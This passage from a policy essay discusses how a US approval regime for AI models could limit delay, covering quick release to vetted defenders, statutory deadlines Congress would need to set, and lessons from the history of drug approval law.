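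Holding back a model can also delay those defenses. Two weeks after Anthropic gave selected organizations access to Mythos Preview, Mozilla said it had used the model to find and patch 271 security flaws in Firefox. An approval regime should therefore have a quick way to release a model to vetted defenders, even when the model isn't safe enough for the public.

The regulator should also track the best open models and speed up reviews of closed models that are no more dangerous than those. It can't approve them automatically, because a closed service may be easier to use and reach far more people, and because each company could point to the last bad release to justify its own.

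### What Congress would have to settle

Salvador ranks research on overhead as less urgent than work on tests and conditions, but he wants companies and agencies to pursue it before approvals begin. Some of that research can't start much sooner, because the trial run with a real model will be the first chance to record how many days are spent on tests, waiting and repeats.

The main rules can't wait, because they belong in the statute. These include the deadline, the effect of missing it, the categories of change, and the power to approve sites and methods in advance. Support for newcomers also needs money from Congress. The agency can adjust details later, such as the number of days for each kind of change, but it can't treat a missed deadline as a refusal if the law says it means approval.

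The history of drug law suggests that a mistake in the approval rules could last a long time. The 60-day rule stayed in force for 24 years, and Congress replaced it only after thalidomide was in the news. Congress took another 30 years to pass the law that let the FDA charge companies for faster reviews.

The people drafting the safety conditions also need to think about delay from the start. They could list an estimated testing time with each draft condition and note which tests can run in parallel. Twenty conditions that each need three days of testing would take 60 days if tested one after another, but perhaps only a week if the company could run most of the tests at once.
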